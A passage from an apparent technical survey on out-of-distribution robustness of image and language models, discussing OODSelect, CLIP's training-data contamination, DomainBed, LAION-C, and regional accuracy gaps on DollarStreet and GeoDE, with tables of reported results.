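| OOD test data | Number of examples | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
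| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions also hold with rank correlations, and give the X-rays as an example. The conclusions do hold for the X-rays and the online comments. At hospital 5, however, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so a minority of unusual models probably produced the negative figure. On PACS, the search found only a small subset, and the rank correlation there also has the opposite sign.

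### Whether the selection explains the result

One objection is that the researchers searched for subsets with a negative correlation, so finding some is unsurprising. With thousands of images to choose from, a search could probably find such subsets in almost any dataset by exploiting chance differences between models.

The best answer to this is that Salaudeen and colleagues split the models. They used 60% for the search, 20% to choose the best configuration, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. A subset that exploited the quirks of particular models should not give the same result on others. Similar architectures might share quirks, so they also ran a version in which each model family, such as ResNets, appeared in the search or the final test but not both. For the X-rays, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusion held. This control rules out chance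 as an explanation for the large subsets. It doesn't show whether a new batch of X-rays from the same institution would contain a similar subset, because the search and the final test used the same images.

Using fewer images did not by itself change the correlation much. It was 0.84 on a random subset of 55,000 X-rays and 0.89 on a random subset of 1,000 TerraIncognita pictures, almost the same as on the full sets.

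As another control, Salaudeen and colleagues took the images that the most models had misclassified. Correlations between ID accuracy and accuracy on these images were mostly near zero, and they infer that OODSelect does not simply collect difficult or mislabelled images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if nearly every model is wrong on the hardest few hundred images, their accuracies vary too little to correlate with ID accuracy. On some larger sets of hard images, the correlation was negative. It was −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest X-rays. On the 2,500 hardest slides from hospital 5, the rank correlation was −0.74, compared with +0.26 on OODSelect's own subset of that size.

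Wrong labels could also produce an inverse relation, since a better model will disagree with them more often. They can't account for most of a set of 55,000 X-rays, but a minority of mislabelled images could contribute a good part of the negative correlation. Differences in labelling rules would have the same effect. The X-ray collections used for training follow different annotation guidelines, and a model that learned their conventions well could do worse on borderline patients at an institution with other conventions. That would be concept shift, and the remedy would be to agree on the labels rather than remove a spurious feature.

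The make-up of the subsets partly supports the spurious-correlation explanation. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the presence of support devices, and a label for pleural conditions was more common among them (68% against 61%). In the bobcat examples shown from TerraIncognita, the search selected infrared pictures and partly hidden animals, and left out well-centred animals in daylight. These differences show which cases are affected, but not which feature misled the models. The researchers also had language and vision models describe the subsets, but the results were inconsistent.

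The subsets are also specific to models trained on these data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models without further training, models with higher ID accuracy also tended to be more accurate on the selected examples. This held for every image dataset they report, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the ID data and the selected examples may both be unfamiliar to such models, or both may have been in their training data.

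### How common such failures are in use

The 77% in the X-ray result is the share of images in the subset, not a failure rate. The correlation shows how consistently accuracy on those images falls as ID accuracy rises, but not how far it falls. Suppose each extra point of ID accuracy lowers accuracy on the 55,000 selected images by 0.1 points. The total number of correct answers would still rise if accuracy on the remaining 16,433 rose by a little over 0.3 points. A hospital with patients like those in the full set would then be better off with the model that has the higher ID accuracy, even though most of its patients would be slightly worse off.

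The size of a subset also depends on the search, which gathers as many examples as it can while keeping the correlation negative. The subsets are not samples of the cases that a clinic or wildlife survey receives, so their size doesn't measure how often a user will meet a similar mixture. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of combining unlike examples. In the conference version, they write that it "can be" one, which is closer to what their evidence supports.

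They also respond to the view that a correlation which helps on average should not count as spurious. They argue that the average is too narrow a measure, because people in the affected subset get worse predictions regardless of what happens to everyone else. Whoever uses the model has to decide how much weight to give those people, and needs accuracy figures by group to do so.

OODSelect needs hundreds of models and a label for every OOD example to produce such figures, but its results can still help others decide which groups to test. Researchers whose wildlife survey relies on infrared pictures could label a few hundred of them and compare the candidate models on those, instead of choosing by the average alone.

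## Checking that the test is still unfamiliar to the model

The general vision-language models that did well on Salaudeen and colleagues' selected examples were trained on huge collections of web images, which makes it hard to say which tests are out-of-distribution for them. ImageNet-Sketch, for instance, contains black-and-white sketches of the objects in ImageNet. Such sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained only on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but sketches are common on the web. If a web-trained model scores well on ImageNet-Sketch, the score alone doesn't show whether the model can recognise objects in a new style or has already seen thousands of sketches.

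### CLIP's gains and where they came from

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which they trained on 400 million web images and the text that came with them. CLIP has an image network f and a text network g, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for an image and other images' captions. To classify a picture x, the user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class c with the highest similarity

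cos(f(x), g(description of c))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. This is called zero-shot classification, because the user supplies no labelled examples.

Zero-shot CLIP models cut the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven naturally shifted test sets by up to 75%. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost about 6. This gain depended on using CLIP without further training. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's collection procedure, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

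CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes of its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images, then trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, and neither was nearly as robust as CLIP.

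They then kept the web images and removed most of the language. One network first learned from the YFCC images without their captions, then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Other methods with a training objective like CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. Rewording the class descriptions raised effective robustness only by lowering the model's accuracy, as random guessing does. Earlier work had already ruled out the amount of data as the explanation.

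Fang and colleagues concluded that the robustness came almost entirely from which images were in the training data. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images that nobody has labelled. The experiments did not show which property of the images mattered. Training on varied images may have given the network features that also work on new kinds of image, or the training data may have included images like those in the tests.

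### Near-copies and whole styles

Radford and colleagues checked whether CLIP's training data contained copies of test images. Across 35 datasets, the median share of test images with a detected copy was 2.2%. Removing those images rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and the largest change was 0.6. But this comparison can mislead because the copied images may be easier or harder than the rest, a criticism made in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024). In one video dataset, many of the "copies" were black frames between scenes, and CLIP was about 20 points less accurate on them.

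Retraining without the suspect images avoids the problem. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training set. They measured the similarity between images with a CLIP model's image features. They had good reason to suspect training images that resembled test images, since a LAION-trained model correctly classified 35% of the test sketches least like anything in LAION and up to 69% of those with duplicates there.

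For each sketch in ImageNet-Sketch, researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely than that picture did. This removed 8.3 million images and left data no closer to the test than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so near-copies explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

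This procedure removes a sketch of a dog that resembles a test sketch, but it leaves many sketches of other things. The 2023 paper acknowledges this and says that testing CLIP on a style it has never seen would require a classifier that could find every image in that style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built one in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on some of those labels. At least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier pruning were renditions.

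They then collected 57 million LAION images that the classifier confidently identified as photographs, called the collection LAION-Natural, and trained CLIP on it from scratch. For comparison, they trained the same model on equally large sets that included renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several sets of renditions contained photographs and vice versa. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the cleaned tests, averaged over five sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

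| Training data (57 million images each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The second row is the best comparison with the first, because the random sample also differs in having many ambiguous images, such as collages. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions. The true effect may be larger, because the "photographs only" model had probably seen some renditions too. On a separate hand-labelled sample, about 5% of the images that the classifier identified as photographs were something else.

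The two papers agree once we separate two kinds of contamination. In sample contamination, the training data contain copies of test items. In domain contamination, they contain other items of the same kind, such as different sketches. Sample contamination added a few points to CLIP's score on sketches, while domain contamination accounted for more than half of its accuracy on renditions. A paper that reports only a search for duplicates has not ruled out domain contamination.

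Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data creates an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. The evidence supports this well for renditions. Most rendition scores fell to about 40% of their former level whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million. A larger collection of photographs would therefore probably not have closed the gap, although CLIP's own training set was several times larger. The conclusion does not extend to every shifted test. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as models trained on mixed web images, so exposure to renditions can't explain CLIP's gains there. Shi and colleagues' comparison using two ID tests suggests that familiarity with web photographs may explain them instead.

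### How much one style helps with another

Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat all renditions as one domain, but sketches might reasonably count as a new domain for a model trained on paintings and clip art without any sketches. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this case by training small CLIP models on photographs of every class plus images in chosen styles, keeping the training set about the same size. The table gives accuracy on sketches of one group of classes.

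| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other classes in the test's list of answers | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes not in that list | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on other styles closed about two-fifths of the gap between the first row and the last, so the network did generalise to a new style, though incompletely. There was no comparable gain for "quickdraw" images, which are very simple doodles. Kempf and colleagues found that the network shared fewer internal features between those doodles and the other styles.

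The third row shows that, surprisingly, adding sketches of some classes slightly reduced accuracy on sketches of the others. The researchers suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, which was to assume that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. Accuracy rose when the added sketches showed things that were not possible answers, which supports that explanation. We therefore can't predict how a model will handle a sketch of something it has seen only in photographs just from knowing that its training data include sketches.

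### DomainBed with a web-trained starting point

Many domain generalisation methods now start from CLIP instead of a network trained on ImageNet, and scores on DomainBed have risen. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this improvement comes from the methods themselves. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION predicted accuracy only weakly. They found a much better predictor in alignment, which is the pretrained model's similarity score between the image and a description of its correct class before any further training.

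They split the images from five DomainBed datasets into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" at an alignment of 0.21. They left out images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often had the class name written in them. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. CLIPood and MIRO + MPA, a combination of two older methods, are both designed to preserve what the pretrained model has learned while adapting it to the task.

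| Method | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Model also trained on the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the pretrained model already knows and learn few new features that generalise. The 27.6-point difference between CLIPood's two scores makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The test images were split by alignment, which measures how well the model links an image to its label, and not, as the names of the two parts imply, by whether similar images were in the training data. Low-alignment images are also harder in other ways, often because the object is small, and even the model trained on the target domain lost 15.2 points on them. The researchers also put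 the dividing line where the accuracy of one such method began to rise, so their choice of line created some of the difference.

A fairer measure is CLIPood's shortfall against the model trained on the target domain, which was 6.3 points on high-alignment images and 18.7 on low-alignment ones. Pretraining therefore does seem to explain much of CLIPood's performance. But CLIPood also beat ERM by 10.1 points on the low-alignment images, which suggests that the method helps too. The comparison with ERM is less strict than DomainBed's original one, because each method used its developers' recommended settings instead of settings found by a common search. ERM did worse than the pretrained model with no further training, so adapting a model to new data can destroy useful features.

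Camera traps remain the hardest case. CLIPood scored 58.5% on all the Terra Incognita images, while a model trained partly on the target cameras scored 92.4%. On the low-alignment images alone, the two models scored 19.9% and 83.2%.

### Distortions that the web does not contain

Another solution is to build a test from images that are unlikely to exist online. ImageNet-C, the usual test with artificial distortions, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults such as compression marks to ImageNet pictures, but many of these faults are already present in web images and ordinary photographs. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that models trained on synthetic images, which lack such faults, were much less robust to them. One of these models, SynCLR, scored 80.5% on clean images, compared with 76.7% for MoCo v3, a model trained on real photographs. With one kind of noise added,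 SynCLR scored 43.2% and MoCo v3 scored 57.1%. The two models also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that some of the measured robustness to noise comes from training on noisy photographs.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six stranger distortions, each at five strengths. They rebuilt a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, shifted strips of it sideways and displaced its colours ("glitched"), redrew it with short vertical lines, covered it with geometric shapes, covered it with patches from other photographs ("stickers"), or brightened and darkened squares of it in a checkerboard pattern. The task was to assign each picture to one of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat", so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

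The LAION-C paper checks in three ways whether its distortions are unfamiliar to web-trained models. A search of LAION easily found examples of the kinds of fault in ImageNet-C. LAION-C was also much harder for models than a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. The third check used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in a network's features. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This distance is the most useful of the three checks. Difficulty is weak evidence, because a picture taken in near darkness can be familiar and still be hard to classify. Together, the checks make it likely that images like those in LAION-C are rare on the web, which does contain photo mosaics and glitch art, but they do not prove that there are none.

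Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each row except the last shows the score of the model that did best on that row, so the model differs from row to row. The last row shows the best overall average for a single model.

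| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 19.9 |

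This is good evidence of real progress in handling strange pictures. The ResNet-50 was far behind the average person on every distortion, while the best newer models matched or beat the best people on most of them, even though the pictures were unlike almost anything in their training data. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures also rose, from 81.2% for the ResNet-50 to 89.8% for the model that did best on LAION-C, so the results don't show that any particular robustness technique is responsible for the improvement.

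The comparison with people is less clear. Most of the models had trained on ImageNet, the source of the undistorted pictures, while the participants had only a short practice session with other distortions. The models also appear to have used the background, since some still named the object correctly when the stickers, at their strongest setting, hid about 92% of it on average. Using the background helps when boats are usually on water, but it can also make a classifier fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Models and people tended to make different mistakes, which is consistent with the models' using the background. People still beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

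### Whether artificial distortions say anything about use

Li and colleagues present LAION-C as a stand-in for unexpected input in general. Its images include photographs covered in random stars and circles, which people don't upload in practice. Whether it predicts performance on real faults is a separate question.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied that question for more ordinary distortions. They took models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, and had trained on the same set of driving pictures. They compared each model's score on 15 artificial distortions with its score on real pictures taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. The correlation between the average scores was 0.759. Individual distortions varied much more:

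| Artificial distortion | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a distortion's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Agnihotri and colleagues did not remove the effect of ordinary accuracy, so their conclusion that artificial distortions are a reliable substitute when comparing models is too strong. When Taori and colleagues removed that effect for image classifiers, robustness to artificial corruptions poorly predicted robustness on new photographs.

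Artificial distortions are therefore most useful for finding weaknesses. A developer whose cameras sometimes send damaged images should worry about a model that fails on glitched pictures. But a good score on LAION-C is weak evidence that a model will work in a new hospital or on a new species.

### When wide coverage is enough

A company that sorts customers' drawings has no reason to care whether its model can generalise to drawings or was trained on many of them. The LAION results support this view, since adding renditions to the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. That is a better trade-off than most specialised training methods have achieved. If a developer can collect data like those the model will be used on, or buy a model trained on such data, that is usually the best option.

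Broad coverage in web training data does not ensure good performance on data that are rare online. CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a simple logistic regression trained on the raw pixels, and Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in its training data. Its accuracy was sometimes close to chance on unusual tasks, such as judging the distance to the nearest car. They wrote that CLIP does little to address brittle generalisation, and that the hope of making all data "effectively in-distribution" rests on a naive assumption. Private medical images, output from a new sensor and events later than the training data present the same difficulty. So do unusual combinations of familiar things, such as Kempf and colleagues' sketches of classes that the model had seen only in photographs.

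The practical view also doesn't justify claims beyond the covered data. The random-sample model's 39.6% accuracy on renditions, for example, might be twice what it would achieve on a style that was new to it. If a new method starts from CLIP while its baseline starts from an ImageNet network, any improvement may come from the training data instead of the method.

### Checks with and without the training data

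People who can inspect the training data should first search for near-copies of the test images and report accuracy without them. They should then estimate how many other images of the same kind, such as sketches, the data contains. A random sample can miss a large number of them. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen images is a sketch, the true share is probably below 0.3%, but 0.3% of 400 million is still 1.2 million sketches. To search the whole collection, they can train a classifier on a few thousand hand-labelled examples, and they should report its error rate with the result.

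The strongest check is to retrain the model without the kind of image used in the test. Repeating the full training run is usually too expensive, but a smaller run may be enough. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, the proportion of accuracy that remained after those images were removed was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. The comparison model should be trained on the same number of images, so that the effect of having less data isn't mistaken for the effect of removing familiar images.

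Outsiders can test a closed model on pictures taken after its developers collected the training data. This rules out copies, but not familiar kinds of image. They can also search an open collection such as LAION. If it contains many similar pictures, a closed model trained on the web has probably seen some too, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. When the model's weights are public, testers with labelled examples can measure alignment and report accuracy separately for examples with high and low alignment scores, as long as they also report how a model trained on the target data performs on each group.

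Testers who have no labels can still try distortions that suit the setting where they will use the model. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces DeepBench, which uses a language model to propose realistic distortions for a given setting. Robustness varied considerably among the models it tested across six settings, so a general benchmark score would have been a poor basis for choosing between them. A developer who can't check whether a model saw sketches in training can still report that it scored 45% on them, but shouldn't describe this as generalisation to a style it had never seen.

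## Testing whether a gain carries over to other shifts

A developer can test a model on only a few kinds of shift, but its users will encounter others. A model that scores well on sketches, for example, may or may not work well on photographs from another country.

Better classifiers tend to score higher on every shifted test, so a paper that proposes a robustness method usually needs to show that models with high effective robustness on one test also have it on others. If effective robustness on two tests has correlation r, the best linear prediction for a model z standard deviations above average on one test is r·z standard deviations above average on the other. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between image corruptions and ImageNetV2, so a model two standard deviations above average on corrupted images would probably be only about half a standard deviation above average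 on ImageNetV2.

### Household photographs from around the world

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 vision models, from small ImageNet networks to large CLIP models, on the usual shifted versions of ImageNet and on two collections of photographs of everyday things. DollarStreet has about 38,000 images in 96 classes from homes in 54 countries, chosen to cover a wide range of incomes. GeoDE has about 61,000 images in 40 classes from internet users in 19 countries.

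The table shows how much accuracy rose across the range of models. The slope is the number of points gained on each test for every extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | Improvement (points) | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 37.7 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 63.0 | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.4 | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet | 51.8 | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| Average of Sketch, R and ObjectNet | 62.75 | 1.44 | 0.82 |
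| DollarStreet | 18.9 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| GeoDE | 33.5 | – | – |

A model's ImageNet accuracy was a good guide to its accuracy on the household photographs in DollarStreet, where the fit is closer than on sketches or renditions. Progress carried over at about half a point for every point on ImageNet. Richards and colleagues present this result as a failure of standard benchmarks to reflect progress elsewhere. The title of the conference version, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024), describes more exactly what they measured. In its abstract, they report that progress on ImageNet was 2.5 times as fast as on the global data, but the slopes imply a ratio of 1.9 for ImageNet itself and 2.7 for its shifted versions.

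Part of the difference in slope probably comes from the drawings in CLIP's training data, which help on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Models with equal ImageNet accuracy also differed more on those two sets, which supports this explanation. But ObjectNet contains only photographs and its slope is just as steep, so the drawings can't explain all of the difference.

### Labels that hold the score down

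An ordinary ImageNet classifier can answer only with ImageNet's 1,000 class names. To score these classifiers on DollarStreet, Richards and colleagues used an existing list that pairs each DollarStreet class with one ImageNet class. Some pairs are poor matches. "Cutlery" is paired with "wooden spoon", "toys" with "toyshop" and "medication" with "medicine cabinet", so a model gets credit for a photo of a fork only if it answers "wooden spoon".

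Bad pairs also flatten the slope. If every model gets a share u of the images wrong because of the labels, the slope on the whole set is (1 − u) times the slope on the remaining images. If u is one half, a true slope of 1.06 would appear as 0.53. Nobody has measured u for DollarStreet, but it may well be large. Retraining only the last layer of one vision transformer on 5% of the DollarStreet training data raised its accuracy from 23.5% to 52.8%. The network's features had not changed, so many of the original errors must have come from how it turned features into labels.

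Richards and colleagues matched labels more loosely on GeoDE, accepting up to 25 ImageNet classes for a single GeoDE class, so that a jeep, a taxi and a minivan all count as cars. The same vision transformer scored 65.4% on GeoDE, and the improvement across models was nearly twice as large as on DollarStreet. We would expect this if labels explain some of the slow progress.

CLIP avoids the mapping problem because it can choose among the datasets' own class names. But this means that any difference between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier may partly reflect their different scoring methods. DollarStreet's class names also have problems, since they include both "couch" and "sofa". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), a project to relabel household objects by their function, found wrong labels and Western-centred categories in many geographically diverse datasets.

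### Gaps between regions

In both collections, models did best on images from Europe and worst on images from Africa. ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE, and the best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5. Richards and colleagues report that the DollarStreet gap grew from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the best. Accuracy improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. On GeoDE, progress on ImageNet did not predict any change in the gap. *DataComp* (2023), a study of how to select web data for training, also found that more accurate models had larger gaps between groups on DollarStreet.

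The tripling overstates how much worse the disparity has become, because a model that is wrong about most images everywhere can't have a large gap. Suppose one model scores 25% in Europe and 20% in Africa, and a better one scores 60% and 45%. The gap triples from 5 points to 15, but African users get more than twice as many right answers, and their accuracy relative to Europe falls only from 80% to 75%.

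Income also accounts for part of the gap. According to the image counts in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), 2,141 of DollarStreet's 3,864 African images come from low-income homes, while none of the 2,898 European images do. When Richards and colleagues compared homes in the same income quartile, a CLIP model's gap between Europe and Africa was 6.6 points in one quartile and 8.7 in another. So region still matters at similar incomes, but less than the overall figures suggest. The class list may also add to the gap, because the only label counted as correct for a picture of a roof is "tile roof", which puts places with thatch or metal roofs at a disadvantage.

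### Results from newer models

The newest models in that comparison date from 2023. Later models have kept improving on DollarStreet, and the difference in the rate of improvement looks smaller. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) compares an image-and-text model with its predecessor at the same size and resolution. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.5% on ImageNet, from 77.9% to 83.0% on ObjectNet and from 52.1% to 55.2% on DollarStreet. Given the ImageNet gain, the older slope of 0.53 would have predicted a gain of only about one point on DollarStreet. The new model was also trained on more web pages in languages other than English, which may have helped. Differences between income groups and regions hardly changed.

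*DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large image network trained without labels, gives DollarStreet scores for three generations of such networks:

| Model | Africa | Europe | Gap | Low income | High income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 |
| DINOv2 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 |
| DINOv3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 |

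Here the gap narrowed as models improved, the opposite of what Richards and colleagues found. However, scores for Europe were already close to 90% and had little room to rise. From SEERv2 to DINOv3, error rates fell by similar proportions in the two regions, 32% in Africa and 35% in Europe. The gap also depends on the scoring method. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a 25.7% drop from Europe to Africa for its model, while the table implies 17.5%, so it is unsafe to compare gaps from different papers.

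Ordinary ImageNet classifiers give the clearest evidence that accuracy carries over. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, devised a score that uses only ImageNet pictures. It is high when a model gives similar outputs for two pictures of the same class and different outputs for pictures of different classes. Across 27 models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.984 on ObjectNet and at least 0.905 on a small DollarStreet set. One ranking can't be that close to two others unless those two resemble each other. The correlation between the ObjectNet and DollarStreet rankings must be at least

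0.984 × 0.905 − √(1 − 0.984²) × √(1 − 0.905²) ≈ 0.81

Household objects are close to what ImageNet covers, though, and gains carry over less reliably to tasks that resemble it less. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested models with between 57% and 83% ImageNet accuracy on six datasets collected for practical tasks, such as classifying camera-trap and satellite images. On several of the six, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better.

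### Methods that help with some shifts only

Richards and colleagues also tested five versions of a ResNet-50, each trained with a different technique that had improved results on standard benchmarks. Most of these techniques alter the training images, while anti-aliasing changes the network. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap between Europe and Africa in percentage points.

| Technique | ImageNet | Standard shifted sets | GeoDE gap | DollarStreet gap |
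|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 30.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 76.7 | 32.9 | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Texture debiasing | 76.7 | 31.1 | 4.7 | 16.2 |
| Anti-aliasing | 77.4 | 30.1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 29.4 | 4.4 | 16.1 |

CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, gave the largest gain on ImageNet and the worst score on the shifted sets. Four of the five techniques narrowed the accuracy gap between regions on one collection, GeoDE or DollarStreet, and widened it on the other. Only AugMix narrowed it on both. Each result comes from a single network, without error bars, so some of the smaller changes may be chance. A gap can also narrow because accuracy falls in Europe, and the table doesn't show accuracy by region. Still, CutMix narrowed the gap on GeoDE and widened it on DollarStreet, so whether someone recommended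 it for reducing regional differences would have depended on which collection they tested.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, cite *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) for the finding that larger models and better augmentation improve robustness, and for the warning that robustness to synthetic corruptions may not carry over to real shifts.

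### Removing the effect of ordinary accuracy

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' results on one shifted test carry over to another after accounting for in-distribution accuracy. They used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. They fine-tuned several sizes of two openly available language models, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one dataset (SNLI or MNLI). During training, they repeatedly tested each model on that dataset and seven others.

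Their measure is a partial correlation. For each shifted test d, they fit a curve f_d that predicts the score on d from the ID score s_t at checkpoint t. They then take what is left over,

e_t = (score on d at checkpoint t) − f_d(s_t)

and correlate these residuals between two tests. The residual is much like effective robustness, except that the prediction comes from checkpoints of one model instead of many different models.

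An invented example shows why this matters.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Test A | 52 | 58 | 68 | 82 |
| Test B | 38 | 52 | 62 | 68 |

Accuracy on both tests rises with ID accuracy, and the correlation between the two tests is 0.94. The best-fitting straight line predicts ID accuracy minus 10 for test A and ID accuracy minus 20 for test B. The residuals are +2, −2, −2, +2 for A and −2, +2, +2, −2 for B. The partial correlation, controlling for ID accuracy, is therefore −1, because whenever the model does better than expected on one test, it does worse than expected on the other by the same amount.

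Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the real data. Partial correlations were positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. Neither model size nor training dataset explained the differences.

The raw scores also show how misleading one test can be. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each family's largest model after training on SNLI. Guessing would score 50% on every test.

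| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
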